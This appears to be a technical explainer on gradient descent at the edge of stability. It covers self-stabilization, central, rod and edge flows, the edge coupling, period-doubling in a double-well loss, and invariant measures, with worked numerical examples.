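The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss. The curvature along u, uᵀHu, varies with the weights, and the expansion contributes ½x² times its gradient. At θ̄ this curvature equals S. Since u is the direction of greatest curvature, rotating it slightly does not change uᵀHu to first order, so the gradient of uᵀHu is ∇S. The term does not cancel as the weights oscillate, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Each update subtracts η times the gradient, so it includes a step of −½ηx²∇S. During the oscillation, gradient descent on the loss therefore also performs gradient descent on the sharpness,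 more strongly as the oscillation grows. Damian, Nichani and Lee call this *self-stabilization*.

A loss with two weights is enough to reproduce the cycle. Let

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.02y

This is a valley whose floor lies along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the floor slopes gently downward as y increases, so moving downhill makes the valley narrower. With η = 1, the threshold is y = 2 and the updates are

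x(t+1) = (1 − y(t))x(t)
y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.02 − x(t)²/2

Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 2 gives:

| Step | Curvature y | Distance from the floor, \|x\| | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.100 | −0.030 |
| 6 | 2.09 | 0.124 | −0.026 |
| 12 | 2.13 | 0.234 | 0.016 |
| 18 | 1.96 | 0.372 | 0.096 |
| 24 | 1.81 | 0.153 | −0.015 |
| 30 | 1.90 | 0.053 | −0.035 |
| 36 | 2.01 | 0.038 | −0.039 |

y rises while |x| is below 0.2, because the slope of the floor affects y more than the oscillation does, and falls when |x| is above 0.2, where the oscillation is stronger. By step 18 the curvature is below the threshold, so the oscillation shrinks, and y eventually starts to rise again. If y had stayed fixed at 2.09, x would have grown without bound.

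### The central flow

Each swing in a real network is hard to predict. Even with one unstable direction, the cycles are very sensitive to the starting point, and with several, the motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues argue that the average path is much easier to predict and is enough for most purposes.

The two-weight example shows why training continues at the edge of stability. Over the 36 steps in the table, y returned almost to where it started, so the upward and downward pushes on it must have nearly cancelled. This requires x² to average about 0.04, whatever the shape of the cycle, and it averaged 0.039.

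The same reasoning works for any loss with one unstable direction. Over a few oscillations x averages to zero, so the term xSu drops out of the average gradient, while ½x²∇S leaves ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x². If one unit of time corresponds to one step, the center follows

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)]

By the chain rule, the sharpness then changes at the rate

dS/dt = η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

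where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The positive part is progressive sharpening, and the part with σ² is the reduction due to oscillation. Experiments show that the sharpness stays close to 2/η, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues set dS/dt to zero, which leaves only one possible value for the variance:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

In the example, ∇S = (0, 1) and −∇L = (0, 0.02) on the valley floor, so σ² is 0.04 and the typical swing is 0.2. The derivation starts from the observed fact that the sharpness hovers at 2/η and gives the size of oscillation needed to keep it there.

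Substituting σ² back into the equation for the center gives the *central flow* for one unstable direction:

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L − (⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracket is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed. The averaged weights therefore follow gradient flow, except that they cannot move in the direction that would raise the sharpness. They move along the boundary of the *stable region*, the set of weights with sharpness at most 2/η. Damian, Nichani and Lee had already proved a similar result under certain conditions. The averaging argument is less rigorous, but it extends more easily to several unstable directions.

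In the two-weight example, y is the only direction along the valley, so the center stops at y = 2. Progress can continue if the valley floor has more dimensions. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example in which the floor is a plane with coordinates y₁ and y₂. The sharpness is 3 plus the distance from the origin, and the floor slopes downward as y₁ increases. At η = 0.3, the stable region on the floor is a disk of radius 3.67. The center moves in the direction of increasing y₁ until it reaches the rim, then slides along the rim toward (3.67, 0), the lowest point in the disk.

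### Several unstable directions

When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces the single variance σ²:

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩]

Here ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of the two matrices, and the gradient acts only on H. Cohen, Damian and colleagues impose three conditions on Σ: it must stop eigenvalues at 2/η from rising further, it may contain oscillation only in directions whose curvature is exactly 2/η, and, like any covariance matrix, it cannot have negative eigenvalues. Together these conditions determine Σ uniquely. If no eigenvalue is at the threshold, Σ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. If gradient flow would lower an eigenvalue that is at the threshold, the eigenvalue can fall below 2/η, and the run can leave the edge of stability.

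On the Vision Transformer, the central flow stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow drifted steadily away from them. With three eigenvalues at the threshold, the weights' displacement in each unstable direction looked erratic, but the average squared displacement matched the corresponding eigenvalue of Σ. This is strong evidence for the averaging argument, because Σ is computed entirely from derivatives of the loss along the flow and is not fitted to the observed oscillation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues report similar agreement for other architectures and learning rates.

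The approximation loses accuracy as the learning rate increases. On some problems, higher-order terms cause small errors in Σ that add up over a long run, and a large spike in the loss can also make the prediction inaccurate. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, which is a significant limitation for classifiers.

### A measure of progress that never rises

A run at the edge of stability has a higher loss than the center of its oscillation, because the weights are usually partway up the valley walls. In a direction with curvature 2/η, a displacement of x adds ½(2/η)x² = x²/η to the loss. On average, then,

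average loss ≈ L(θ̄) + tr(Σ)/η

where tr(Σ), the trace, is the total variance over all unstable directions. In the two-weight example the floor at y = 2 has a loss of −0.04 and the oscillation adds about 0.04, so the average loss is close to zero.

L(θ̄) can never rise along the central flow. With one unstable direction it changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η(‖∇L‖² − ⟨∇S, ∇L⟩² / ‖∇S‖²)

The subtracted quantity is the squared length of the gradient's component along ∇S, which cannot exceed ‖∇L‖². Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove the same for any number of unstable directions, and call the loss along the central flow a hidden progress metric. An ordinary training curve also includes the loss added by the oscillation, so it can spike even when the loss along the central flow has not risen. To estimate L(θ̄), one can measure the loss at a running average of the weights, or lower the learning rate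 and wait for the oscillation to die down.

A large gradient at the edge of stability is weak evidence that training is making rapid progress. Most of the gradient at the actual weights points across the valley and cancels out over time, so its squared length is much larger than at the center of the valley.

The formula also shows that the constraint can slow the decrease in loss. At any given point, the central flow lowers the loss no faster than gradient flow, which would lower it at the rate η‖∇L‖². The learning rate sets both the speed of the flow and the size of the stable region. In Berthier's example, raising η from 0.3 to 0.4 speeds up the motion by a third but shrinks the disk's radius from 3.67 to 2, so the run reaches its endpoint sooner but at a higher loss.

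### What the total loss drop implies

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, takes a different approach that does not require cutting off a Taylor series. Let d(t) = θ(t+1) − θ(t) be the step at time t, and let r(t) be the curvature of the loss in the direction of that step, averaged along the step with more weight near its start. Taylor's formula with an exact remainder gives

L(θ(t+1)) − L(θ(t)) = ⟨∇L(θ(t)), d(t)⟩ + ½r(t)‖d(t)‖²

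For gradient descent ∇L(θ(t)) = −d(t)/η, so the change in the loss is −½‖d(t)‖²(2/η − r(t)). The loss falls on a step exactly when r(t) is below 2/η. Let Q be the sum of the squared step lengths over the first K steps. Adding up the changes and dividing by Q gives

weighted average of r = 2/η − 2(L(θ(0)) − L(θ(K)))/Q

where each step counts in proportion to its squared length. This identity is exact for every twice-differentiable loss. The total drop is limited if the loss has a lower bound, so if Q keeps growing, the last term shrinks toward zero and the average curvature approaches 2/η. Litman trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 steps at each of four learning rates, and the weighted average converged to 2/η each time.

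Litman presents this as the reason training is forced to the edge from any starting point. That seems too strong, because the argument depends on Q becoming large compared with the loss drop. When the steps are small and smooth, the loss falls by about ‖d(t)‖²/η per step, so Q is about η times the total drop. The last term is then about 2/η, and the identity only expresses the average curvature as the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

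The one-weight valley with S = 10 provides a simple check of the identity. At η = 0.05, each step halves the distance to the minimum. From x = 1, the loss falls by 5 in total and Q is 1/3, so the identity gives a curvature of 40 − 30 = 10, which matches S and is well below the threshold of 40.

The identity forces the average to within 10% of 2/η only if Q is at least 10η times the loss drop. A run can achieve this by bouncing back and forth across a valley, as happens at the edge of stability. A run that settles into a flat enough minimum satisfies the identity without ever coming near the threshold. The identity therefore constrains runs that keep oscillating, but it doesn't explain why they start.

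### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η, but not why it rises to that level. On a quadratic loss, the sharpness is constant, so a run that begins below the threshold stays below it. Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe the rise, called progressive sharpening, as theoretically unexplained. Their central flow computes the increase from the measured gradient of the loss without explaining its origin.

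The loss (uv − 1)²/2 from the discussion of linear stability shows one way sharpness can rise during training. From u = v = 0.1, gradient flow moves along the line u = v to the minimum at (1, 1). The sharpness first falls from 0.99 to 0.5, then rises to 2. The weights have to grow to produce the right output, and larger weights make the output more sensitive to a change in either one. Similar effects may occur in deep networks, but this example doesn't establish that they are the main cause of rising sharpness there.

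Berthier also assumes that training pushes sharpness upward, by giving the loss a steep valley whose floor slopes down toward higher sharpness. Berthier considers it largely an open problem why the losses of deep networks have this shape, and cites a toy problem in which the sharpest directions correspond to uncertain features of the task.

### Three time scales

Unlike gradient flow, the central flow cannot be the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, because 2/η would then go to infinity and no run would ever reach it. Berthier instead keeps η fixed and writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley and εh is a gentle slope. The two-weight example has this form with ε = 0.02. As ε shrinks, three kinds of motion separate:

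- The weights switch sides of the valley at every step.
- The size of the oscillation and the sharpness go through self-stabilization cycles, which take a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε.
- The center drifts along the valley over a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

In the example, small cycles take about 31 steps. Dividing ε by four would double this to 63, while the drift along the floor would take four times as long. Berthier finds that the central flow describes the drift, and that the oscillation and the fluctuations in sharpness are smaller corrections of size √ε. The derivation is formal. It matches terms of equal size but does not bound the error, and it assumes the limiting path stays in the stable region, so Berthier treats the results as well-supported conjectures instead of theorems.

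The analysis also explains a pattern in real runs. While one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the fluctuations in sharpness tend to die down, but when a second eigenvalue reaches it, they grow again and persist. A fully connected network that Berthier trained at η = 0.03 showed this pattern. With one unstable direction, the cycles can shrink until the weights oscillate by a constant amount. With two, an oscillation along one fixed line gives a covariance matrix of rank one, but holding both eigenvalues at the threshold generally requires rank two, so the line of oscillation must keep turning.

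It is less clear why the cycles die down with one direction. In the two-weight example they get wider, since |x| starts at 0.1 and later falls to 0.038. Berthier's version of the example includes a term proportional to x³, which can make the cycles shrink. What makes them shrink in neural networks is unknown.

### Flows that retain the cycles

Other models from 2026 average over only the switching of sides, so they can still describe self-stabilization cycles. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three equations, for the center θ̄, the direction u and the size x of the oscillation:

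dθ̄/dt = −½[∇L(θ̄ + xu) + ∇L(θ̄ − xu)]
du/dt = 2[Hu − (uᵀHu)u]
dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

In this model, one step of gradient descent takes η units of time. The center follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. The oscillation's direction turns toward the top eigenvector, and its size grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. Feedback between the center and the oscillation keeps the sharpness near this threshold, although the equations don't fix it there. This makes the model a better test of the mechanism than one that imposes the constraint.

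Edge flow also takes less compute to simulate than the central flow. Each step of edge flow requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, about three times as much compute as a gradient descent step. Each step of the central flow requires computing the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and solving an optimization problem.

The *rod flow* of Regis and Chewi treats two consecutive weight settings as the ends of a rod. With θ̄ as its midpoint and δ as half the displacement between the ends,

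dθ̄/dt = −ηḡ
dδ/dt = ηΔg − 2δ

where ḡ is the average of the gradients at θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ, and Δg is half their difference. For a short rod, Δg is approximately Hδ, so δ grows in directions with curvature above 2/η and shrinks in all others.

Regis and Chewi derive both the rod flow and the central flow from one function of two consecutive weight settings, the edge coupling. They also show that a rod, which points in only one direction at a time, can represent several unstable directions by swinging back and forth among them. The average of δδᵀ over these swings is the covariance matrix Σ of the central flow. In a run with two unstable directions, they measured the distance between Σ and δδᵀ on a scale where values near 1 mean the matrices are very different. The distance was 0.69 when they took δδᵀ from a single step and 0.06 when they averaged it over 250 steps.

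| Model | Motion averaged out | Sharpness at the edge | What determines the size of the oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Switching sides and self-stabilization cycles | Exactly 2/η | The requirement that sharpness not exceed 2/η |
| Rod flow | Switching sides | Fluctuates around 2/η | An equation for the half-displacement δ |
| Edge flow | Switching sides | Fluctuates around 2/η | An equation for the size x |
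| Berthier's expansion | None; it separates the three motions | 2/η plus a small fluctuation | A self-stabilization cycle for each position along the valley |

Regis and Chewi tested these flows on three image classifiers with 30,634 to 156,710 weights, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Under gradient descent, every flow that models the oscillation stayed more than ten times closer to the center of the real trajectory than gradient flow. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best on the fully connected and convolutional networks. On a small Vision Transformer, the flows that model the oscillation were within a factor of two of each other, with the central flow slightly ahead. The extra detail in the rod flow sometimes improves the predicted path, but the coarser average already provides most of the improvement over gradient flow.

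Prediction became harder as more directions became unstable. In a longer run on the fully connected network, the error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, and about doubled when a third did. Even then, both flows had less than a tenth of gradient flow's error.

### What starts the oscillation

While the sharpness is below 2/η, the component of each step along the top eigenvector shrinks. By the time the sharpness reaches the threshold, this component may be so small that it takes many steps to grow back, and the sharpness keeps rising in the meantime.

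When the two-weight map starts at the threshold with x = 0.1, the curvature peaks at 2.13. With x = 10⁻⁸, it climbs to about 2.93 before the oscillation is large enough to lower it. By then the magnitude of x is nearly doubling at every step, the correction drives y below zero, and the run diverges. Berthier found the same failure in a similar example after removing a small slope across the valley that had kept the weights slightly off the floor. Berthier conjectures that the central flow is accurate only if something keeps disturbing the weights across the valley, such as a slope of this kind, noise or numerical error.

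In the networks that Regis and Chewi trained, storing the weights as 32-bit numbers added rounding error of about 10⁻⁸ along the sharp direction, which was enough to keep the oscillation from dying out completely. Their simulated rod had no such noise and began to self-stabilize too late, so they gave it a minimum length. Edge flow likewise starts with a small positive x. Marion reports that a larger starting x makes self-stabilization begin sooner and can reduce the loss spikes at the onset.

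Marion also noticed that an earlier version of rod flow missed the onset altogether. Regis and Chewi found that this version measured the oscillation by the average squared gradient, which mostly reflects steady drift before the edge of stability, so the rod pointed along the path instead of across the valley. The newer version uses only the difference between consecutive gradients, which cancels the drift.

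### Adam and AdamW

For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. Oscillation can lower it in two ways. It moves the weights toward flatter regions, as in gradient descent. It also makes the gradients larger, which increases the number that the optimizer divides by and so reduces the preconditioned sharpness even where the Hessian stays the same. Cohen, Damian and colleagues conclude from their central flow for RMSProp that the optimizer adapts its steps to the local curvature, and that the oscillation also steers it toward regions where it can take larger steps.

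Regis and Chewi extended the rod flow and the central flow to momentum, Adam and AdamW. With Adam's usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the preconditioned sharpness in their three networks settled near the 38/η threshold. On the fully connected network and the Vision Transformer, both flows stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the real trajectory than a model without oscillation, and on the convolutional network they stayed about six times closer. The central flow's error was only 10% to 40% larger than the rod flow's.

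For AdamW, Regis and Chewi trained the fully connected network with η = 10⁻⁵. Both flows settled at the correct preconditioned sharpness and again followed the weights more accurately than the model without oscillation. Weight decay did not prevent self-stabilization in this run. All these runs used full batches. They have not proved a bound on how far the flows can deviate from the actual weights.

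### Measurements in a small transformer

Farid looked for the edge of stability in a transformer with a single block, two attention heads and a width of 32. He used full-batch gradient descent to train it to predict the next token in sequences from a random process, trying 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4 from each of three random starting points. In the 144 runs that trained successfully, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. The sharpness thus adjusted to the learning rate over a roughly hundredfold range.

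The curvatures mentioned earlier, 5% to 14% above the threshold, come from 26 of these runs, which Farid continued while computing the top six eigenvalues at consecutive steps. Between two and six of these eigenvalues were above 2/η at any time, with a median of four. But the curvature along the actual steps was within 0.2% of 2/η in every run, as Litman's identity requires when the squared steps are large compared with the loss drop. Each step combines several directions, so its curvature is an average that can equal 2/η even when the largest eigenvalue is higher.

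Part of the excess may also come from where the sharpness is measured. Farid computed the eigenvalues at the weights themselves, while Cohen, Damian and colleagues computed them at midpoints between steps, which are nearer the valley floor. In the two-weight example at y = 2, the sharpness is exactly 2 on the floor and 2.02 at a displacement of x = 0.2. This difference is much smaller than Farid's excess, though it could be larger or smaller in a transformer.

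The top eigenvectors at consecutive steps were nearly perpendicular, with a median angle of 86 degrees. Farid concludes that the largest eigenvalues form a cluster whose members change order at every step. This makes the sharpness easy to underestimate. The standard method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the top eigenvector. Researchers often save time by starting from the previous step's answer. If the top direction has changed, the method can return an average over the cluster, which hides how far the largest eigenvalue is above 2/η. A measured sharpness of exactly 2/η in a transformer could therefore be partly an artifact of the method. Farid's model is tiny and trained without minibatch noise, so these percentages may not carry over to large language models.

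## Cycles and stable distributions in place of a resting point

At learning rates above 1, no minimum of the loss (uv − 1)²/2 attracts gradient descent. Just above that rate, many runs still stay bounded. Their weights keep moving, either in a repeating cycle or irregularly, but averages over time, such as the average loss, can still converge.

### The double well

If the two weights of that network start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, and one number u describes the run. It follows the same map as gradient descent on the *double well*

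L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4

which has minima at u = 1 and u = −1 and a hump between them at 0. The slope is u(u² − 1), so the update is

u(t+1) = u(t) − ηu(t)(u(t)² − 1)

The curvature is 3u² − 1, which equals 2 at both minima. The multiplier there is therefore 1 − 2η, so it reaches −1 at η = 1.

A few steps are easy to do by hand. Take η = 1.1 and u = 0.78. Then u² − 1 is −0.392, so the step adds 1.1 × 0.78 × 0.392 = 0.336 and u becomes 1.116. Now u² − 1 is 0.245, the step subtracts 0.301, and u becomes 0.815. Four learning rates give four kinds of run from the same start:

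| Step | η = 0.8 | η = 1.1 | η = 1.27 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 1 | 1.024 | 1.116 | 1.168 | 1.238 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.815 | 0.628 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 1.009 | 1.116 | 1.111 | 0.597 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.815 | 0.780 | 1.174 |
| 5 | 1.003 | 1.116 | 1.168 | 0.509 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.815 | 0.628 | 1.075 |
| 7 | 1.001 | 1.116 | 1.111 | 0.825 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.815 | 0.780 | 1.220 |

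At 0.8 the weight converges to the minimum. At 1.1 it settles into a *period-two orbit*, alternating between two states. At 1.27 it repeats every four steps, and at 1.5 the table shows no repetition.

In the second run, the slope is −0.274 at a weight of 0.815 and +0.274 at a weight of 1.116. A plot of the slope's magnitude would be a flat line at 0.274, although the weight never comes to rest. The midpoint of the orbit is 0.965, slightly on the flatter side of the minimum.

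Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out the whole sequence for this loss. The two values of the orbit are

½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

A small displacement from the orbit is multiplied by 9 − 2(1 + η)² every two steps. This factor is 1 at η = 1, where the orbit first appears, and falls to −1 at η = √5 − 1, about 1.236. There the period-two orbit stops attracting and an attracting cycle of four appears, followed by cycles of 8, 16 and so on as η increases. The doublings occur at ever smaller increases in η and accumulate at about 1.302. Above that value the motion is irregular, except in some narrow ranges of η where a cycle attracts again. The irregular motion stays on one side of the hump until η reaches 1.598, above which it can cross. At η = 2 it fills the range from −√2 to √2, and at higher rates nearly every run diverges.

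Mathematicians knew these cubic maps long before anyone connected them with training. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) derived one from gradient descent on a quadratic regression problem and sorted the learning rates into five phases. Hofmann extends the analysis to a chain of 2n equal weights. If the learning rate is c/n, the minimum loses stability at c = 1 for every depth. As n goes from 1 to infinity, the value of c where the period-two range ends rises only from 1.236 to 1.252, and the value where the doublings end rises only from 1.302 to 1.327. The double well therefore approximates deep chains of this kind well, though they still have only one effective weight.

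When the two weights of the original network start slightly unequal, each step multiplies their difference by 1 + η(uv − 1). On the orbit at η = 1.1, this factor alternates between 0.63 and 1.27. Their product is 0.80, so the difference shrinks by a fifth every two steps. Hofmann calls this effect balancing. The oscillation moves the weights toward the flattest part of the valley, but even there the valley is too sharp for them to settle at this learning rate.

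### The edge coupling

Stationary points of the loss give the fixed points of gradient descent but none of its cycles. Litman's paper on the origin of the edge of stability introduces a function of two weight settings, x and y, that gives the period-two orbits as well. Litman calls it the *edge coupling*:

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

To find its stationary points, set the gradient with respect to each argument to zero:

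∇L(x) − (x − y)/η = 0, which rearranges to y = x − η∇L(x)
∇L(y) + (x − y)/η = 0, which rearranges to x = y − η∇L(y)

The first equation means that gradient descent takes x to y, and the second that it takes y back to x. If x = y, both equations reduce to ∇L(x) = 0, and x is a fixed point. If x and y differ, they form a period-two orbit. Conversely, every fixed point and every period-two orbit satisfies both equations, so these are exactly the stationary points of A.

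Some of these orbits repel the weights. In the double well, one such orbit alternates between u and −u, where u² = 1 + 2/η. At η = 0.5, u = √5. In the discussion of linear stability, runs along the line u = v diverged beyond this value. A displacement from the orbit grows 36-fold every two steps, so no run settles there, but the orbit marks the boundary between runs that converge and runs that diverge.

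The second derivatives of A at a fixed point reveal the stability threshold. Let v be an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λ. Moving x and y together along v gives A a curvature of 2λ. Moving them apart, one along v and the other along −v, gives

2(λ − 2/η)

At a minimum where all curvatures are between 0 and 2/η, A therefore curves upward when the two points move together in the same direction and downward when they separate. The curvature along the separation changes sign at λ = 2/η, where the multiplier 1 − ηλ passes −1.

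The same threshold applies to a step of any length, if curvature means an average over the step. Let d be the step from x to y, and let H̄ be the average Hessian along the line between them. The gradient changes by H̄d over the step, so the next step is (I − ηH̄)d, and the weights return after two steps exactly when

H̄d = (2/η)d

Corollary 3.1 of Litman's paper mistakenly has −2/η here, but Theorem 2.2 has the correct sign. With the minus sign, the second step would be three times as long as the first and in the same direction. On the orbit at η = 1.1, the curvature is 0.99 at one end and 2.74 at the other, and its average along the step is 1.82, which is 2/η.

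Litman also derives a bound for weights that only approximately return after two steps. If they end up 1% of a step length from where they started, the average curvature along the step is within 0.5% of 2/η. Unlike Litman's identity for the curvature averaged over a whole run, this bound applies to a single step. It also suits neural networks better than a result for exact cycles, because at the edge of stability their weights nearly return after two steps while slowly drifting.

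### When small cycles appear

A Taylor expansion of the coupling shows on which side of the threshold small period-two orbits exist. For one weight, let L₂, L₃ and L₄ be the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss at the minimum. Half the distance between the two points, a, then satisfies

a² ≈ (2/η − L₂)/Q, where Q = L₄/6 − L₃²/(2L₂)

In the double well the derivatives are 2, 6 and 6, so Q is −8 and a² = (1 − 1/η)/4, which agrees with Hofmann's exact formula. This is positive only for η above 1. The size of the orbit grows continuously from zero, so a learning rate slightly above the threshold causes only a small oscillation.

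For the loss x²/2 + x⁴/4, by contrast, the curvature increases on both sides of the minimum, Q is +1, and the orbit exists only below the threshold η = 2. At η = 1 the update is x(t+1) = −x(t)³, and the orbit alternates between 1 and −1. Runs that start between these values converge to zero, and runs that start outside them diverge. As η rises toward 2, the orbit shrinks toward the minimum, and past 2 there is no small cycle for the weights to settle into.

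Litman proves that for two-layer linear networks of any hidden width, the orbits appear at learning rates above the threshold. In a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 5 outputs, the measured size of the oscillation grew as the square root of the amount by which the learning rate exceeded the threshold, as the expansion predicts.

The edge coupling identifies cycles as well as the fixed points that the loss identifies, and unlike the loss it depends on the learning rate η. Changing η moves the period-two orbits but not the fixed points. When x = y, the coupling equals 2L(x). Regis and Chewi use the coupling much like a loss. Their rod flow moves the midpoint of two consecutive weight settings downhill on the coupling and the separation between them uphill.

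Cycles of more than two steps are not stationary points of the coupling. For the double well at η = 1.27, the stationary points include the minimum and the period-two orbit around it, both of which repel the weights, but not the four-step cycle that attracts them. The coupling's second derivatives at the period-two orbit don't reveal the switch to period four either. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (Regis, 2026) shows that the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives changes sign only when a two-step multiplier passes 1, whereas the switch happens when a multiplier passes −1. This limitation matters because long cycles are common in such maps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) constructs orbits of every period for a small factorization loss.

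### Cycles with momentum

A period-two orbit with momentum must repeat the velocity as well as the weights. If the weights alternate between x and y, the velocity alternates between y − x and x − y. The step from x to y then gives

y − x = β(x − y) − η∇L(x), so y = x − (η/(1 + β))∇L(x)

This is plain gradient descent with the smaller learning rate η/(1 + β). Momentum therefore has the same period-two orbits as gradient descent at that rate, and the matching coupling, which Regis derives, is

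L(x) + L(y) − (1 + β)‖x − y‖²/(2η)

The curvature threshold becomes 2(1 + β)/η, which matches the linear analysis. Regis derives this function from a larger one that depends on two full training states, including their velocities. Regis also constructs another function for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the weights.

With momentum β = 0.9, the minima of the double well lose stability at η = 1.9, and at η = 2.09 the weights can alternate between 0.815 and 1.116, as they did without momentum at η = 1.1. They approach this orbit more slowly with momentum, because small displacements from it are multiplied by 0.9 on average every two steps, compared with 0.18 for plain gradient descent.

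A stable cycle requires curvature that varies with the weights. On a quadratic loss, where curvature is constant, period-two orbits exist only if the curvature in some direction equals the threshold exactly. Every displacement in that direction then starts its own orbit, as in the run that alternated between 1 and −1 in the first table of the one-weight valley, so none of these orbits attracts the weights.

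### Large networks with gradients that stay large

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested whether ordinary training ends at a stationary point. They trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with the standard schedule, which starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 passes through the data. Within each stage, the training loss leveled off, but the length of the full gradient stayed roughly constant instead of approaching zero.

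They then examined several ordinary explanations. To check whether the learning rate was too high, they trained with constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the gradient did not vanish at any of them. To check whether training was too short, they extended the run at 0.01 from 90 passes to 300. It made no clear progress after about the 50th pass, and the gradient did not shrink. Transformer-XL, a language model they describe as differentiable, showed the same pattern on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-103, which suggests that kinks in the ReLU activation were not responsible.

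Sampling error was another concern, because estimating the full gradient from part of the data overstates its length. For ImageNet, the estimated length fell from 2.68 to 0.72, 0.71 and finally 0.70 as the sample grew. This leveling off is good evidence that the true length is not zero.

In contrast, the gradient of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 did go to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the models fit their training data. The CIFAR-10 network could fit nearly all of its training examples, whereas the ImageNet and WikiText models could not, and every example's gradient is small near an exact fit. The finding that the gradient does not go to zero therefore applies to models that do not fit their data, and it does not contradict the theory of exact fits for models that do.

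Minibatch noise alone keeps SGD moving when no exact fit exists, so a gradient that stays above zero is not surprising in itself. Its dependence on the learning rate is. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) works out the case of a quadratic valley with curvature S and gradient noise of variance σ². The weight's long-run distribution is a bell curve around the minimum with variance

ησ²/(S(2 − ηS))

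Lowering η should then shrink both the jitter and the typical full gradient, as it does for the two-example loss from the discussion of fixed points. But Zhang and colleagues found that smaller learning rates left larger gradients on ImageNet. Noisy motion within a fixed valley cannot produce that result, so the weights must have reached places where the loss has a different shape.

In 2026, Farid removed the noise altogether by training a one-block transformer on full batches, and none of the 144 successful runs settled at a fixed point. He subtracted the slow downward trend from the last 400 losses of each run and measured how strongly each remaining fluctuation predicts the next, on a scale where −1 means perfect alternation. At the ten smallest learning rates, the medians for the three starting points were between −0.99 and −0.97, close to a period-two orbit on top of a slow descent.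 At learning rates of 1 and above, they were between −0.66 and −0.32, which indicates much less regular motion. This resembles the sequence in the double well, but Farid does not claim a full series of doublings, because 400 steps of a drifting loss are too few to identify cycles longer than two. The drift also means that the runs had not yet reached their long-run behavior.

### Distributions that an update leaves unchanged

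Zhang and colleagues use a two-weight example to show how averages can settle while the weights keep moving. The loss is

L(θ₁, θ₂) = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂

with a largest curvature of 100, so gradient descent is sure to converge to stationary points only below η = 0.02. The example becomes simpler in the variables p = θ₁ + θ₂ and q = θ₁ − θ₂ + π. The loss is then −50(cos p + cos q), with a minimum of −100 at p = q = 0, and each variable follows its own copy of one map:

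s(t+1) = s(t) − 100η sin s(t)

At η = 0.01 the multiplier at the minimum is 0. A start at s = 1 leads to 0.159, then 0.0007, then practically zero. At η = 0.04 the multiplier is −3, and a start at 1.318 gives

1.318 → −2.555 → −0.340 → 0.995 → −2.360 → 0.458 → −1.311

The last value is almost the negative of the first. Since flipping the sign of s only flips the sign of the next value, the next six steps nearly repeat these values with opposite signs, and after 12 steps s is 1.324. The run keeps passing close to the same 12 values. In the paper's simulation of 2,000 steps, the last 500 also stayed around a few points. The loss changes at every step, but its average over time settles at about −18 by this calculation, far above the minimum.

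An *invariant measure* is a probability distribution over training states that one update leaves unchanged. If F is the update map and μ the distribution, then for every region A of the state space

μ(A) = μ(F⁻¹(A))

where F⁻¹(A) is the set of states that F sends into A. If many runs have weights drawn from μ and each takes one step, every individual run may move, but the collection has the same distribution as before. The average of the loss, or of any other quantity computed from the state, is therefore also the same.

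The simplest invariant measure puts all its probability on a fixed point. On the double well at η = 1.1, another puts half on 0.815 and half on 1.116, where the average loss is 0.022. At η = 2 the motion is irregular, yet Hofmann gives its long-run density exactly:

1/(π√(2 − u²)) for u between −√2 and √2

The density is highest at the two ends of the range. A typical run spends only about 13% of its steps within 0.1 of a minimum, and its average loss is 1/8. The loss never converges, but its average can be predicted without simulating the run. The fixed point at u = 1 also has its own invariant measure, although almost no run ends there. A map can have many invariant measures, so identifying one does not establish that training leads to it.

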